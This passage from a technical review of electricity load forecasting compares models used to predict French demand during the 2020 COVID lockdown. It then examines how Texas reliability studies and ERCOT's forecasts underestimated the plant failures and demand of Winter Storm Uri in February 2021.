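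Chronos-2, a large general-purpose forecasting model used without training on French load, had the highest error, at 2.45%. Its errors were largest on public holidays and in cold spells, and cold spells are when a French operator has the least spare capacity. It did better in a separate test on six other European countries, where temperature has less effect on load.

*GraphToolbox* (2026) reports larger gains from neural networks that pass information between France's 12 regions. On data from 2019, two additive models had national errors of about 1,200 MW, while an average of five runs of one such network had an error of 824 MW. If that network's regional errors had been independent, they would have partly canceled, leaving a national error of 458 MW. As with the million households, much of the remaining error comes from regional forecasts being too high or too low at the same time.

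### The first weeks of lockdown

The French lockdown began at midday on 17 March 2020, though people had already changed their routines the day before. Degremont and Beeker (2020), citing RTE, reported that daily consumption was 15% to 20% below that of a normal March over the first two weeks, and found that weekdays resembled public holidays. Obst and colleagues found that the daily load pattern had become more like a Saturday's.

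Enedis, which runs most of France's local networks, estimated that electricity consumption fell by about 10% overall during the lockdown. It fell by about 18% among larger businesses connected at medium voltage and by 20% among small and medium-sized ones. It barely changed among households and the smallest businesses combined, because people at home used more. Enedis calculated these figures by subtracting actual consumption from what its forecasting model predicted for a normal period, so the forecast's error was a useful estimate of the lockdown's effect.

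From 16 March to 15 April, the unadapted GAM had a MAPE of 4.83%, about three and a half times its normal error, and an RMSE of 2,961 MW. From then until 7 June, its MAPE was 3.12%. The model mainly overpredicted demand, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues pool all the half-hours in these averages and plot the error over time only for 8:00 to 8:30 p.m. In that half-hour, the unadapted model kept overpredicting long after the first shock.

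The error lasted even though the model used the previous day's load, which reflected the lockdown by the second or third day. The model had also learned how load normally changes from one day to the next, including the jump from Sunday to Monday when businesses reopen. It still added most of that jump during lockdown, when the businesses stayed shut.

Operators elsewhere had similar trouble. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared published day-ahead forecasts for a sample of days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's operator overestimated load by 1.28% in 2019 and 5.39% in 2020, even though by then Californians had been at home for a month and forecasters had adjusted their methods.

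### Updating the model

Obst and colleagues tried three main ways to repair the French model. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested every method on the same periods.

The first was a Kalman filter, a procedure that revises a model's coefficients after each new observation. They kept the shapes of the fitted curves and let the filter change only how strongly each one counted. If $f(x_t)$ is the list of values from the curves and $\theta_t$ is the list of multipliers, the model becomes

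$$y_t = \theta_t^{\top} f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is a random change in the multipliers from one day to the next. Once the day's load is known, the filter updates its estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + K_t\,\bigl(y_t - \hat\theta_t^{\top} f(x_t)\bigr)$$

The gain, $K_t$, determines how far one day's error moves the multipliers. It is large when the multipliers are very uncertain and small when the daily noise is large.

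A filter that adapts faster recovers sooner from a sudden change in load, but its forecasts are less accurate in quiet periods. Suppose that load drops suddenly by 10%. A filter that corrects 5% of the remaining gap each day still has 70% of the gap left after a week, while one that corrects 50% each day has less than 1% left. In quiet periods, however, the fast filter reacts to random daily errors. If these are independent, its typical error will be about 15% larger than that of a correct model left unadjusted, compared with about 1% larger for the slow filter.

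Obst and colleagues got around this by building the lockdown's start date into the filter. On that date alone, they greatly increased the assumed variance of $\eta_t$ so that the first days of lockdown could change the multipliers substantially.

The second method, fine-tuning, started from the coefficients of the historical model and, for each new forecast, adjusted them in 50 to 100 small steps to reduce the error on the lockdown days so far. Unlike the filter, fine-tuning could change the curves themselves, but in practice almost all the changes were to the coefficients on the previous day's and previous week's load. The Monday coefficient fell sharply because people were no longer returning to work on Mondays, and the Saturday coefficient rose because Friday's load was now almost as low as Saturday's.

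Both methods need some days of lockdown data before they can improve the forecast. The third method used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar model to Italian load and fine-tuned it on the Italian lockdown. They then scaled the resulting changes in the coefficients for the difference in size between the two countries' loads and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, this method had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadapted model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break.

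| Method (MAPE) | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, lockdown date not given | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, lockdown date given | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French lockdown days | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes transferred from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
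| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Unadapted GAM, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Italian correction became harmful in the second month, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand and the transferred model had about twice the error of the unadapted one. Treating every day as a Saturday predicted too little load, so it was less accurate than making no adjustment in both periods. It still improved the weighted combination in the first month, because its underestimates offset the other methods' overestimates. Without it, the combination's error would have been 3.01% instead of 2.54%.

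Much of the improvement came from a person supplying the lockdown date. Obst and colleagues also ran a more rigid version of the filter, which assumes that the multipliers never change. Its error in the first month was 4.81%, almost the same as the unadapted model's. Giving it the date reduced the error to 2.79%, which was lower than the more flexible filter's error without the date. A forecaster could have supplied the date in March 2020 because the government announced it, but many changes in behavior are not announced.

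The researchers ran these tests after the event, so they could choose methods that suited what had happened. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes a somewhat harder test, a day-ahead forecasting competition covering the unstable period after spring 2020. De Vilmarest and Goude won it with models adapted in a similar way, but they say they used trial and error during the evaluation, and they report results only for the final version of their method.

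Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, used a method that does not require a date. They ran 16 corrections, each with a different memory for past errors, and shifted weight toward whichever had recently been accurate. The best single correction had a nominal memory of about 1,000 days before the lockdown and about 44 days during the eight-week lockdown. Their combined forecast of daily load had an RMSE of 1,086 MW in the lockdown, compared with 3,201 MW for a fixed GAM. They chose the method's settings using only data from 2018, but they designed the method knowing what happened in 2020.

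Their comparison also includes TabICL, a recent foundation model for tables of data, which received all the data available before each forecast. Its error was 29% lower than the fixed GAM's before the lockdown, but only 8% lower during it, at 2,944 MW. A few weeks of new behavior probably had little effect on the forecasts because the data also contained eight years of old examples. When Wang and colleagues added a daily index of how strict government restrictions were, the error fell to 1,133 MW. A forecaster could have learned almost nothing from the two models' accuracy in 2019 about how they would perform in April 2020.

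### Phone data and weekend data

Another approach is to measure people's activity directly instead of inferring it from the calendar. Chen and colleagues gave a neural network data from Google and Apple on how much people were traveling. Only a few months of such data existed, so they trained the network on several similar regions at once. They tested it on 12 regions in the first half of May 2020. For France, a network trained on data from 2018 and 2019 had an error of 22.7%. Retraining it on recent months reduced the error to 8.3%, adding the travel data reduced it to 5.9%, and training on several regions together reduced it to 4.1%. Across all 12 regions, the final version was on average about four times as accurate as the original network.

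A weak baseline exaggerates that gain. Chen and colleagues treat the original network as a stand-in for the models operators were using, but the unadapted GAM in Obst and colleagues' test had an error of only 3.1% for France from mid-April to early June, without phone data. The two tests cover different dates, and Obst and colleagues used actual rather than forecast temperatures. Even so, the 22.7% error is little evidence of how well French forecasters were doing in practice.

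Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested three types of model on New York City. A neural network's error rose from 3.10% before the lockdown to 8.63% during it. Adding mobility data reduced the error to 5.25%, and the other two models improved by similar amounts. Updating the models on new observations made almost no difference, although it had worked well in France. The most likely explanation is that the French methods gave new observations far more weight.

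Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, studied New York State over the ten weeks after its stay-at-home order. They trained three types of neural network only on weekends from before the lockdown, when most people had been at home. The error of one network fell from 5.32% to 3.85%, and the other two also improved. Adding mobility data from phones to ordinary training reduced the first network's error only to 5.21% and made the other two less accurate. COVID-19 case counts were even less useful. Weekend training can be used from the first day of a lockdown because the data already exist, but the French Saturday model shows that lockdown demand may not resemble weekend demand closely enough to rely on this method alone.

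Phone data may be more useful once forecasters have a long record of it. From September 2022 to March 2023, high energy prices and a national campaign to save energy reduced French demand about as much as the first lockdown had. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) used records from the mobile network Orange, which has 30% to 40% of the French market, and improved on the best existing forecasts by about 10%. An index of how many people were at work had a strong effect on national demand, while measures of tourism and of where people were living had no significant effect.

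### Forecasting a year ahead

The day-ahead GAM's forecasts were too high because it gave too much weight to the time before the lockdown. Zimmermann and Ziel's year-ahead model had the opposite error. It estimates the current level of demand and assumes that this level will persist, so forecasts that started in spring 2020 carried the low lockdown level forward for twelve months. Demand recovered soon after the restrictions ended, and these forecasts were therefore too low for much of the year.

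Zimmermann and Ziel then gave the model the actual dates of all the lockdowns, which no forecaster could have had. It estimated that a lockdown reduced French load by 5.6 GW. Across all their test forecasts for France, the average error fell only from 3.76 GW to 3.60 GW, and a version that did not use the current level of demand had a lower error of 3.53 GW. In Germany, the version with the dates was the most accurate by a small margin.

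A forecaster who knew the dates of a lockdown would still not know how people would behave during it. By mid-November 2020, a week into France's second lockdown, demand was only about 5% below the pre-crisis projection, a much smaller fall than in March. A model that represents lockdowns with a single on-off variable has to assign the same effect to both. The day-ahead methods could learn the size of each fall from the first few days of data, whereas a year-ahead forecast has to assume it. ERCOT faced the same difficulty in Texas when it used an economic projection from April 2020 to forecast demand for the winter of 2020–21.

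### Low demand and its risks

An overestimate of load is usually safer than an underestimate. Operators keep too many power plants ready, and customers pay for fuel and reserves they did not need, but an underestimate can leave the operator short of capacity, as in Texas in February 2021. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) cites an estimate that a 1% reduction in forecast error saves up to several hundred thousand dollars for each gigawatt of peak load. For France, whose daily peak averaged 58 GW in 2022, that would be up to tens of millions of dollars a year. The French overestimate in spring 2020 was therefore expensive, but it did not leave the country short of power plants.

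Low demand made the grid harder to run. Long transmission lines raise the voltage when they carry little power, and large generators normally help to hold it down. RTE's *L'équilibre offre-demande d'électricité pour l'été 2020* (2020) described high voltages on weekends and public holidays, when demand was lowest and fewer nuclear reactors than usual were available to control them. France also had surpluses of up to 6,000 MW to export on such days. Excessive voltage contributed to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

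Britain also had to manage low demand, which fell to 13.4 GW on the night of 28 June 2020, then the lowest on record, according to *Ancillary services in Great Britain during the COVID-19 lockdown* (2021). Wind and solar power met much of the reduced demand, so fewer gas and coal plants were running. With less spinning machinery to steady the frequency, the operator had to buy more backup services. In its outlook for that summer, NESO (2020), the British system operator, said that managing low demand was just as important as managing peaks.

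ENTSO-E's *Summer Outlook 2020 Report* (2020), which reviews the previous winter and the start of the pandemic, records difficulties with voltage and unusual power flows but no customers cut off for lack of generation. European operators relied mostly on the markets to balance supply and demand, and turned down wind and solar plants only as a last resort.

In its own outlook for the summer, RTE assumed that demand would return to normal, reasoning that any slower recovery would only reduce the risk of a shortage. That was a cautious assumption for judging whether France had enough power plants, but an incautious one for judging the risk of high voltage or surplus power. Those problems get worse as demand falls, so a single demand forecast cannot be cautious about them and about shortages at the same time.

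The lockdown eventually created a risk of shortage by disrupting maintenance at nuclear plants. RTE (2020) reported in June that EDF had cut its estimate of 2020 nuclear output in April, from at least 375 terawatt-hours to about 300. By November, RTE (2020) expected 13 reactors to be out of service at the end of February because of the postponed work. It warned that several days at 2 to 7°C below normal in January or February could leave France short of electricity, with rotating power cuts as the last resort. ENTSO-E's *Winter Outlook* (2020) also singled out France as the country where some risk would remain even after operators had used their emergency resources. In the end, France did not need the rotating cuts.

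## Texas blackout risk studies before February 2021

Winter Storm Uri put an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation out of service for more than two days in February 2021, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Three studies published in the months before the storm had assessed whether Texas would have enough power. One simulated the year 2024, and the other two covered the coming winter. None allowed for outages close to that scale, although a freeze ten years earlier had left about a third of ERCOT's fleet unavailable.

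### A grid without a reliability standard

ERCOT commissioned the simulation from Astrapé Consulting, which delivered it on 15 January 2021. Carden and Dombrowsky (2021) point out in *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins* that ERCOT, unlike every other electricity system in North America, had no reliability standard and no required reserve margin. Texas relied instead on prices to attract new plants. When capacity ran short, the wholesale price could rise to $9,000 per MWh, and in theory investors would keep building until another plant would not earn back its cost.

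Carden and Dombrowsky assumed that a new gas turbine costs $93,500 per MW a year, and estimated that its average revenue would fall to that level at a reserve margin of 12.25%. Much of that average came from a few very expensive years. In the median simulated year, the turbine earned only about two-thirds of its cost.

At the 12.25% margin, the LOLE was 0.5 days a year, five times the limit of 0.1 that most North American planners use. Texas would have needed a 15.75% margin to meet that limit. Total cost was lowest at an 11% margin, where the LOLE was 0.84 days a year.

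These results describe 2024, not the winter of the storm. The 12.25% margin was an estimate of where the market would settle in the long run, so the results were not quite a forecast for 2024 either. The plants that ERCOT then expected to have in 2024 would have given it a margin of 16.34%, at which the simulated LOLE is below 0.1. In this model, Texas was on course to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard, which it had not adopted.

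### Ten thousand years and forty winters

For each reserve margin, Carden and Dombrowsky simulated 2024 hour by hour, 10,000 times. They took the weather of each year from 1980 to 2019, combined it with five levels of error in the long-range load forecast (none, 2% or 4% too high, and 2% or 4% too low), and ran every combination with 50 random draws of plant breakdowns:

$$40 \times 5 \times 50 = 10{,}000$$

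The model weighted the 40 weather years equally and treated large forecast errors as less likely than small ones. It recorded a shortage whenever load plus a minimum reserve of 1,000 MW exceeded available capacity. At the 12.25% margin, the average shortage lasted 2.9 hours and cut off 1,541 MW of load.

The 10,000 simulated years contain only 40 different winters, each repeated 250 times with new breakdowns. Repeating the winter of 1989 improves the estimate of the risk in that winter, but not in a colder one. Even the cold winters in the sample affected the results mainly through load, because the model left out the ways extreme cold can stop many power plants at once.

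### The exclusion of frozen plants

Carden and Dombrowsky disclosed this in their eighteenth footnote. They explained that their study, like similar ones, was about having enough plants to meet the summer peak, so they had not tried to model power line failures, problems with gas pipelines and deliveries, or "common mode failures related to winter weather extremes". In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several components fail together. Carden had co-written a warning about such failures in 2011. But the summary of the 2021 study gives the LOLE of 0.5 without this qualification.

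The rest of the outage model was also based on ordinary conditions. The breakdown rates came from 2018 and 2019 and averaged 5.9% across the fleet. *2020 EORM Study* (Carden 2020), a set of draft slides for ERCOT's stakeholders, described the outages as calibrated to historical summer performance. Carden and Dombrowsky compared the model with the three days of highest load in 2018, all in July. The model looked pessimistic on that test, with about 3,200 MW of plant broken down on average, while the real figure was about 2,100 MW.

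Such a model all but rules out a mass failure, as a rough calculation shows. A fleet of 400 conventional units of 170 MW each would have close to the study's total capacity. If each unit were out 5.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 4,000 MW would be out on average, with a standard deviation of about 800 MW. Losing a third of the fleet would take out nearly 23,000 MW, more than 20 standard deviations above the average. Real units differ in size, and some share equipment, so the true spread would be wider. Even so, no feasible number of simulated years would produce a day with a third of the fleet out, although ERCOT had already had one.

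### What the 2011 freeze had shown

Before the cold spell of February 2011, ERCOT and the other affected utilities expected no trouble meeting demand. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) found that they all had adequate reserve margins. ERCOT began the first day with 3,100 MW of fast reserves, above the required 2,300 MW. Over that day and the next, 193 of its generating units failed or lost part of their output, a cumulative loss of 29,729 MW. At the worst point, about a third of the fleet was unavailable, including plants on scheduled outage. ERCOT shed 4,000 MW of load in rotating cuts that affected 3.2 million customers.

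Across the Southwest, the weather directly caused 67% of the lost generation. Water froze in pipes, valves and the thin sensing lines that carry pressure readings, and ice formed on wind turbine blades. The cold indirectly caused at least another 12%, mostly because gas plants could not get fuel. Gas wells had frozen too, and the electricity shortage made the gas shortage worse. Loss of power to pumps and compressors caused or contributed to more than a quarter of the production outages in two of the region's main gas fields.

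Eight days after the blackouts, Texas set a new record for winter load, and ERCOT did not have to cut off any customers. The weather was slightly warmer and less windy, and many of the emergency repairs and protective measures were still in place. A study that tested only whether Texas had enough capacity for its winter peak would have missed the difference between the blackouts and the record day.

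The 2011 freeze was severe, but FERC (2011) told its commissioners that a very similar event in 1989 had also forced ERCOT to shed load, and that nobody had used the lessons of 1989 to prevent the 2011 outages.

Adding these freezes to the 2021 study would have barely changed its main result. If Texas can expect two of them every 40 years, each causing one day of shortage, they would add 0.05 days a year to the LOLE, raising it from 0.5 to 0.55. The depth of the cuts doesn't affect this figure, as with the six-unit grid's storm, though the 2011 cuts were more than two and a half times as deep as the model's average shortage.

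### How much weight to give a rare year

Planners who use past weather in their risk studies have to decide how likely each year's weather is to recur. In Texas the argument was mostly about 2011, which had both a February freeze and an exceptionally hot summer.

ERCOT's *2016 LTRA Probabilistic Reliability Assessment* (2016), which Astrapé also produced, used 13 weather years, from 2002 to 2014. Equal weights would have given each year a probability of 7.7%. But 2011 produced far more unserved energy than any other year, and ERCOT reduced its probability to 1%, based on federal data about how rarely summers are that hot. Because the weight applied to the whole year, the February 2011 freeze also got a probability of 1%. Two such freezes between 1980 and 2016 would suggest a probability closer to 5%.

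This made no difference to the estimated winter risk, which was zero because the model put every shortfall in June, July or August. Its worst winter peak was 15.56% above normal, compared with 5.37% for its worst summer peak, so winter load was much harder to predict. ERCOT reasoned that winter was still safer because the normal winter peak was so much lower than the summer one, which would hold if plants were as reliable in a freeze as on a mild day.

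The 2021 study gave 2011 the same 2.5% weight as each of the other 39 years, although Carden and Dombrowsky noted that some people called it a 1-in-100 weather year. With 2011's weather, the model predicted about 17,080 MWh of unserved energy at the 12.25% margin, compared with an average of 2,171 MWh over all 40 years. That average depends heavily on the weight given to 2011. If the other years shared the remaining weight equally, the average would be about 1,940 MWh with a 1% weight for 2011 and about 2,960 MWh with a 7.7% weight.

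Carden and Dombrowsky also tried using only the most recent 15 years, because summers had been getting hotter. This raised the margin the market would support to 13.25% and left reliability about the same. It was a reasonable test of summer risk but would have been a poor test of winter risk, because it left out the freezes of 1983 and 1989.

Changing the weights could not have corrected the footnote's omission. The simulation of 2011 included that February's high load but assumed that plants ran at their usual rates, so even a weight of 100% on 2011 would not have shown the freeze's effect on the plants.

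### ERCOT's winter scenarios

ERCOT (2020) published its assessment of the coming winter on 5 November. Unlike the simulation, the assessment was a short list of scenarios, and ERCOT said it did not indicate how likely any of them was. It helped meet a state requirement to assess the grid's adequacy in extreme weather. ERCOT's manager of resource adequacy said his team had studied a range of risks under normal and extreme conditions and believed there was enough generation.

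The first four columns of the table are ERCOT's scenarios, in megawatts. The fifth combines two of them, which ERCOT did not do.

| | Expected peak | Expected peak, low wind | Extreme peak | Extreme peak and outages | Extreme peak and outages, low wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 |
| Load | 57,699 | 57,699 | 67,208 | 67,208 | 67,208 |
| Plant outages | 8,616 | 8,616 | 9,413 | 13,953 | 13,953 |
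| Reduction for low wind | 0 | 5,279 | 0 | 0 | 5,279 |
| Capacity left | 16,198 | 10,919 | 5,892 | 1,352 | −3,927 |

In ERCOT's worst scenario, Texas would have had 1,352 MW to spare, less than the 2,300 MW at which ERCOT thought it might have to declare an emergency. If the wind had also been low, Texas would have been 3,927 MW short. By NERC's count, large customers and others who had agreed to cut their use could have covered 2,764 MW of this, leaving a gap of more than 1,100 MW and no reserves.

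Ice can stop wind turbines and gas plants in the same storm, as it did in 2011, so ERCOT's extreme-outage and low-wind scenarios can occur together. ERCOT based its extreme outages on a level exceeded in one winter morning hour in twenty, and its low wind on the lowest twentieth of the hours when other plants were most needed. The argument for keeping the scenarios separate is that, if the two were unrelated, they would coincide in only about one such hour in 400.

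A bigger problem was that ERCOT's extreme scenarios used load from the winter of 2011 but outages from weekday mornings in the three most recent winters, plus an allowance for the fuel shortages of a cold day in January 2018. The worst scenario therefore combined the demand of the 2011 freeze with outages from winters when most plants had not frozen. The outage level was also not very extreme, since it was exceeded in one hour in twenty. A winter has more than 60 weekday mornings, so outages could be expected to reach that level on several of them.

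ERCOT could also have used the 2011 outages in its worst scenario. Losing a third of its 67,529 MW of thermal and hydroelectric plant, the same share as in 2011, would have meant outages of about 22,500 MW instead of 13,953 MW. The scenario's surplus of 1,352 MW would then have become a shortfall of about 7,200 MW, even with normal wind. This estimate is rough, because the fleet had changed since 2011 and some owners had prepared their plants for cold. It would still have been a clear warning, though the outages in February 2021 were about 50% larger than 22,500 MW.

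ERCOT later combined the scenarios. Its worst published case for the winter of 2022–23 assumed high load, low wind, and outages like those of Winter Storm Uri, reduced to account for improvements since the storm (ERCOT 2022). In that case, the grid would be 9,234 MW short even after emergency measures. ERCOT also added 2021 to the weather years behind its expected peak. That peak rose to 67,398 MW, partly because of new loads such as cryptocurrency mines, and was now higher than the extreme peak of two years before. However, ERCOT excluded the second half of February 2021 from its estimate of typical outages, which is sensible if the aim is to describe an ordinary winter and planners also look at the extreme scenario.

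### NERC's reserve margin of 49.8%

NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* for 2020–21 covered Texas on a single page, using ERCOT's data. It put ERCOT's reserve margin at 49.8%, more than three times the reference level of 13.75%, and reported that ERCOT anticipated no reliability issues. It also warned that operators might need emergency measures if extreme demand coincided with extreme outages.

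NERC calculated the margin after subtracting the 2,764 MW of flexible demand from the expected peak:

$$\frac{82{,}284 - 54{,}935}{54{,}935} = 49.8\%$$

A year earlier the margin had been 35.9%. Most of the increase came from a lower load forecast. If the forecast had stayed the same, the additional capacity would have raised the margin only to 38.1%.

The expected peak had fallen by 7.3%, from 62,257 MW to 57,699 MW. Some of the fall was probably due to ERCOT's use of an economic projection from April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, but neither ERCOT nor NERC said how much. The previous winter's forecast had also been too high for January and February 2020, when load peaked at 49,072 MW and 56,128 MW, and this may have been another reason to lower the new forecast.

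The 49.8% winter reserve margin depends heavily on the assumption of average weather. It falls to 27.7% if ERCOT's extreme peak demand replaces its expected peak, and to 6% if extreme outages are also subtracted. Adding low wind output makes it negative. Large winter margins were also normal for a grid built to meet summer air conditioning demand, and an adequate margin had not prevented the 2011 blackouts.

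Load reached 58,598 MW in January 2021 (ERCOT, 2021), about 900 MW above the expected peak for the whole winter. ERCOT's (2021) preliminary count, published in March, put the February peak at 69,692 MW, about 2,500 MW above the extreme-case forecast. An error of that size would have used up the surplus in ERCOT's worst scenario, but plant outages exceeded those in that scenario by about 20,000 MW.

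## Winter Storm Uri in Texas, February 2021

ERCOT's most severe published scenario for the winter of 2020–21 left Texas with 1,352 MW to spare. In the worst hour of Winter Storm Uri, customers wanted 28,345 MW more than the grid could supply. About a third of the difference came from demand that was higher than in the scenario, and the rest came from lost supply. ERCOT kept the grid running by cutting off power to millions of people, some for days in freezing weather.

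### A week of cold before the blackouts

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January that the middle of February could be about as cold as the freeze of 2011, according to FERC and NERC. On 8 February, ERCOT told plant operators to check their fuel supplies, consider postponing maintenance and review their winter procedures. Gas plants put up tarps and temporary insulation and brought in extra staff. Coal plants coated their rail cars to keep the coal from freezing to the sides.

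About 13,700 MW of ERCOT's generation was already out of service that day, including about 3,100 MW for planned work. In its worst scenario for the whole winter, ERCOT had allowed for 13,953 MW of outages. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first, from FERC and NERC, also includes wind and solar farms.

Gas wells began to fail around 7 February, and from 10 February freezing rain coated wind turbines with ice. ERCOT still had enough generation for the rest of that week. Then much colder air arrived, and temperatures fell as low as 6°F (−14°C) in Austin, 8°F (−13°C) in Dallas and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston. On the evening of Sunday, 14 February, ERCOT met a winter record load of 69,871 MW without cutting off any customers.

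### The night of 14–15 February

Plants began to fail rapidly at about 10 p.m. Over the next three hours ERCOT lost roughly another 6,000 MW, and frozen equipment caused more than half of the failures. Load was also falling, as it usually does at night, but not fast enough to make up for the lost generation. Shortly after midnight, fast reserves dropped below the required 2,300 MW, and ERCOT called on customers who had agreed in advance to reduce their use. At 1:20 a.m. it ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts.

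The frequency recovered to 60 hertz (cycles per second) within six minutes, then began to fall again. The generators still running had little spare output, so their governors could do little to slow the fall. Just before the first cuts, the loss of one unit producing 133 MW, about 0.2% of load, had lowered the frequency by 0.03 hertz. Between 1:44 and 1:49 a.m., five more generators failed, removing 1,712 MW. ERCOT's operators responded by ordering larger and larger cuts.

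| Time on 15 February | Total cuts ordered so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 1:57 a.m. | 8,500 MW | 59.689 Hz |
| 2:02 a.m. | 10,500 MW | above 60 Hz |

The frequency fell below 59.4 hertz at 1:51 a.m., starting a nine-minute timer on the protective switches of about 17,000 MW of generation. These switches disconnect a generator before slow running can damage it. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Another 4 minutes and 37 seconds would have disconnected more than a quarter of the generation still running. ERCOT officials gave their board that figure on 24 February. Texas Standard reported that the failures that would have followed could have left Texas without power for weeks or longer.

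FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how widespread a blackout those failures would have caused. ERCOT had one more defense, the automatic switches that disconnect customers at 59.3 hertz. The frequency fell to a low of 59.304 hertz, close enough to trip a few of the switches and cut off 276 MW. The full first stage would have disconnected 5% of load. That might have saved the grid, but FERC and NERC warn that such a sudden cut, on top of the manual ones, could have pushed frequency or voltage too high and tripped more plants.

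The manual cuts worked because operators can disconnect customers within minutes, whereas a frozen power plant may need days of repairs. By 2:30 a.m. the grid was stable enough for ERCOT to order 1,500 MW of demand reconnected.

### Cuts that could not rotate

More plants failed during the day, and by about 7 p.m. on 15 February ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW. ERCOT decides how much load to shed, and local utilities choose which lines to disconnect. The utilities normally rotate the cuts every 20 to 30 minutes, but many had too few lines to rotate among. They had to spare lines that served hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, and to keep at least 25% of load connected so that the automatic switches could shed it in an emergency.

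If critical customers made up another 25% of load, half the load would have been left for manual cuts. Cuts of 4,000 MW, as in 2011, would have been about 5% of the demand expected at the peak on 15 February, and each available line would have been off for about half an hour in every five hours. Cuts of 20,000 MW were about 26% of that demand, so each line would have been off for more than half the time, even with perfect rotation. If critical customers made up 50% of load instead, the utilities would have had nothing left to rotate. In practice they used some of the lines reserved for the automatic switches, which weakened the last defense against another fall in frequency.

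FERC and NERC also give a larger figure, 23,418 MW, for a wider region. It adds 2,718 MW of cuts by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and 700 MW in the southern part of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in parts of the Midwest and South. The total combines the three operators' maximums, which came at different times, so the region never had 23,418 MW of ordered cuts at once.

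SPP and MISO got through these supply shortages with only a few hours of cuts because they could import power from farther east, where the weather was milder. Those imports peaked at nearly 13,000 MW, while ERCOT can import at most 1,220 MW over its ties to other grids. Stronger ties would have helped Texas, though FERC and NERC note that sending more power there would probably have left less for SPP and MISO.

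### Recovery and deaths

Temperatures began to rise on 17 February, which reduced demand, and some plants returned to service that evening. At 11:55 p.m., more than 70 hours after the first cuts, ERCOT told utilities to reconnect everyone. Some customers waited longer because ice had damaged local lines or crews had to restore their power by hand. ERCOT returned to normal operations on 19 February.

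Over 4.5 million Texans lost electricity at some point, some of them for four days, according to a summary by FERC (2021). FERC and NERC's full report, from November 2021, cites at least 210 deaths and connects most of them to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and existing illnesses worsened by the cold. Click2Houston's *Timeline* (2022) gives a later count of 246, but this covers deaths from the harsh conditions in general, including car accidents, so some of those people might have died even if the power had stayed on.

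Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy between $80 billion and $130 billion. If ERCOT had kept the full 20,000 MW cut off for all 70 hours, customers would have gone without 1.4 million MWh. Dividing the lower loss estimate by this overestimate of the lost electricity gives about $57,000 per MWh, more than seven times the value of lost load in FERC's study of reserve margins. The comparison is rough because the losses include indirect ones and the effects of ice-damaged lines, but it suggests that a value suited to a short summer shortage greatly understates the harm from three days without heat.

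### The error in the demand forecast

On 8 February, ERCOT forecast a load of 58,728 MW for 8 a.m. on 15 February. ERCOT later estimated that load at that hour would have been 75,573 MW without the cuts, so the forecast was 16,845 MW, or 22%, too low. The error shrank quickly over the following days. The later forecasts in the table are for the day's peak, which ERCOT estimates would have reached 76,819 MW without the cuts.

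| Date of forecast | Forecast for 15 February | Amount too low |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Load at 8 a.m. | 22.3% |
| 10 February | Peak load | 8.95% |
| 11 February | Peak load | 4.60% |
| 12 February | Peak load | 4.12% |
| 13 February | Peak load | 0.36% |
| 14 February | Peak load | 0.05% |

A load forecast can fail because the temperature forecast is wrong or because customers respond to the temperature differently than the model predicts. In Texas the temperature forecast was probably the main problem. On 13 February, when the next day's weather was fairly clear, ERCOT forecast a peak of 70,327 MW for 14 February. That was only 0.65% above the actual peak of 69,871 MW, a winter record reached that evening before any cuts. If the model had been equally accurate on 8 February, the temperature forecast would account for nearly all of the 16,845 MW error. But part of the improvement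 may have come from the model, because ERCOT began using several load models for different parts of the day that week.

The 0.05% error on the last day is limited evidence of forecast accuracy because the 76,819 MW is itself an estimate. Nobody could measure what disconnected customers would have used. If ERCOT produced the estimate with models similar to those used for the forecast, the two would be expected to agree closely. The forecast for 14 February is better evidence because ERCOT could compare it with metered load.

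The French model failed in 2020 because people had changed their routines, even though its temperatures were accurate. In Texas, by contrast, people turned up their heating much as the load model predicted once it had the right temperatures. *Preliminary Analysis of Texas 2021 Power Outages* (Mann, Biegel et al., 2021) attributes the increase in demand to home heating and reports that over 60% of Texas homes have electric heat pumps. A heat pump draws heat from the outdoor air, which becomes harder as the air gets colder. In severe cold, many systems switch on backup electric heaters that use much more power, so demand can climb steeply.

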